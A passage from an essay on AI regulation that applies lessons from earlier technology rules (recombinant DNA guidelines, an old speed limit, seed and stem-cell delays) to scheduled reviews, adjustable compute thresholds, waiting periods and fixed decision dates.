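The need to review rules on a schedule carries over most clearly. The first recombinant DNA guidelines went 30 months without a revision, five times as long as the lead in the illustration. Vermeer describes the underlying problem, which scholars call the Collingridge dilemma. People can change a technology's design most easily while it is new, when they know least about its effects. By the time they understand the effects, the design is hard to change. Regular reviews don't remove the dilemma, but they limit how long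 a mistaken rule stays in force.

The computing thresholds that AI laws use to pick out the most powerful models are an obvious candidate for review. *Certified Safe* points out that a fixed threshold becomes wrong because cheaper chips bring smaller developers above it, while better methods allow capable models to stay below it. Parliament created a similar problem when it left a speed limit meant for ten-ton steam engines in force for light cars. A waiting period also needs to be adjustable. The version annawang proposes would start at 10 days and could rise to 90, with an exception for emergencies. Officials should also be able to shorten the wait if it turns out to achieve little.

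Fixed dates for decisions are also worth copying. European seed companies and American stem-cell scientists both suffered from not knowing when they could proceed. A developer can plan around a 60-day wait much more easily than around an approval that could take anywhere from two months to two years.

The historical timescales do not carry over. British car makers had years to recover from a late start, and AI developers may not, especially if gains compound. We also cannot infer from the damage done by a near-ban how much harm a duty to publish a safety report will do. American success with recombinant DNA offers only limited reassurance, because the country had a larger lead then and its rivals had similar rules.
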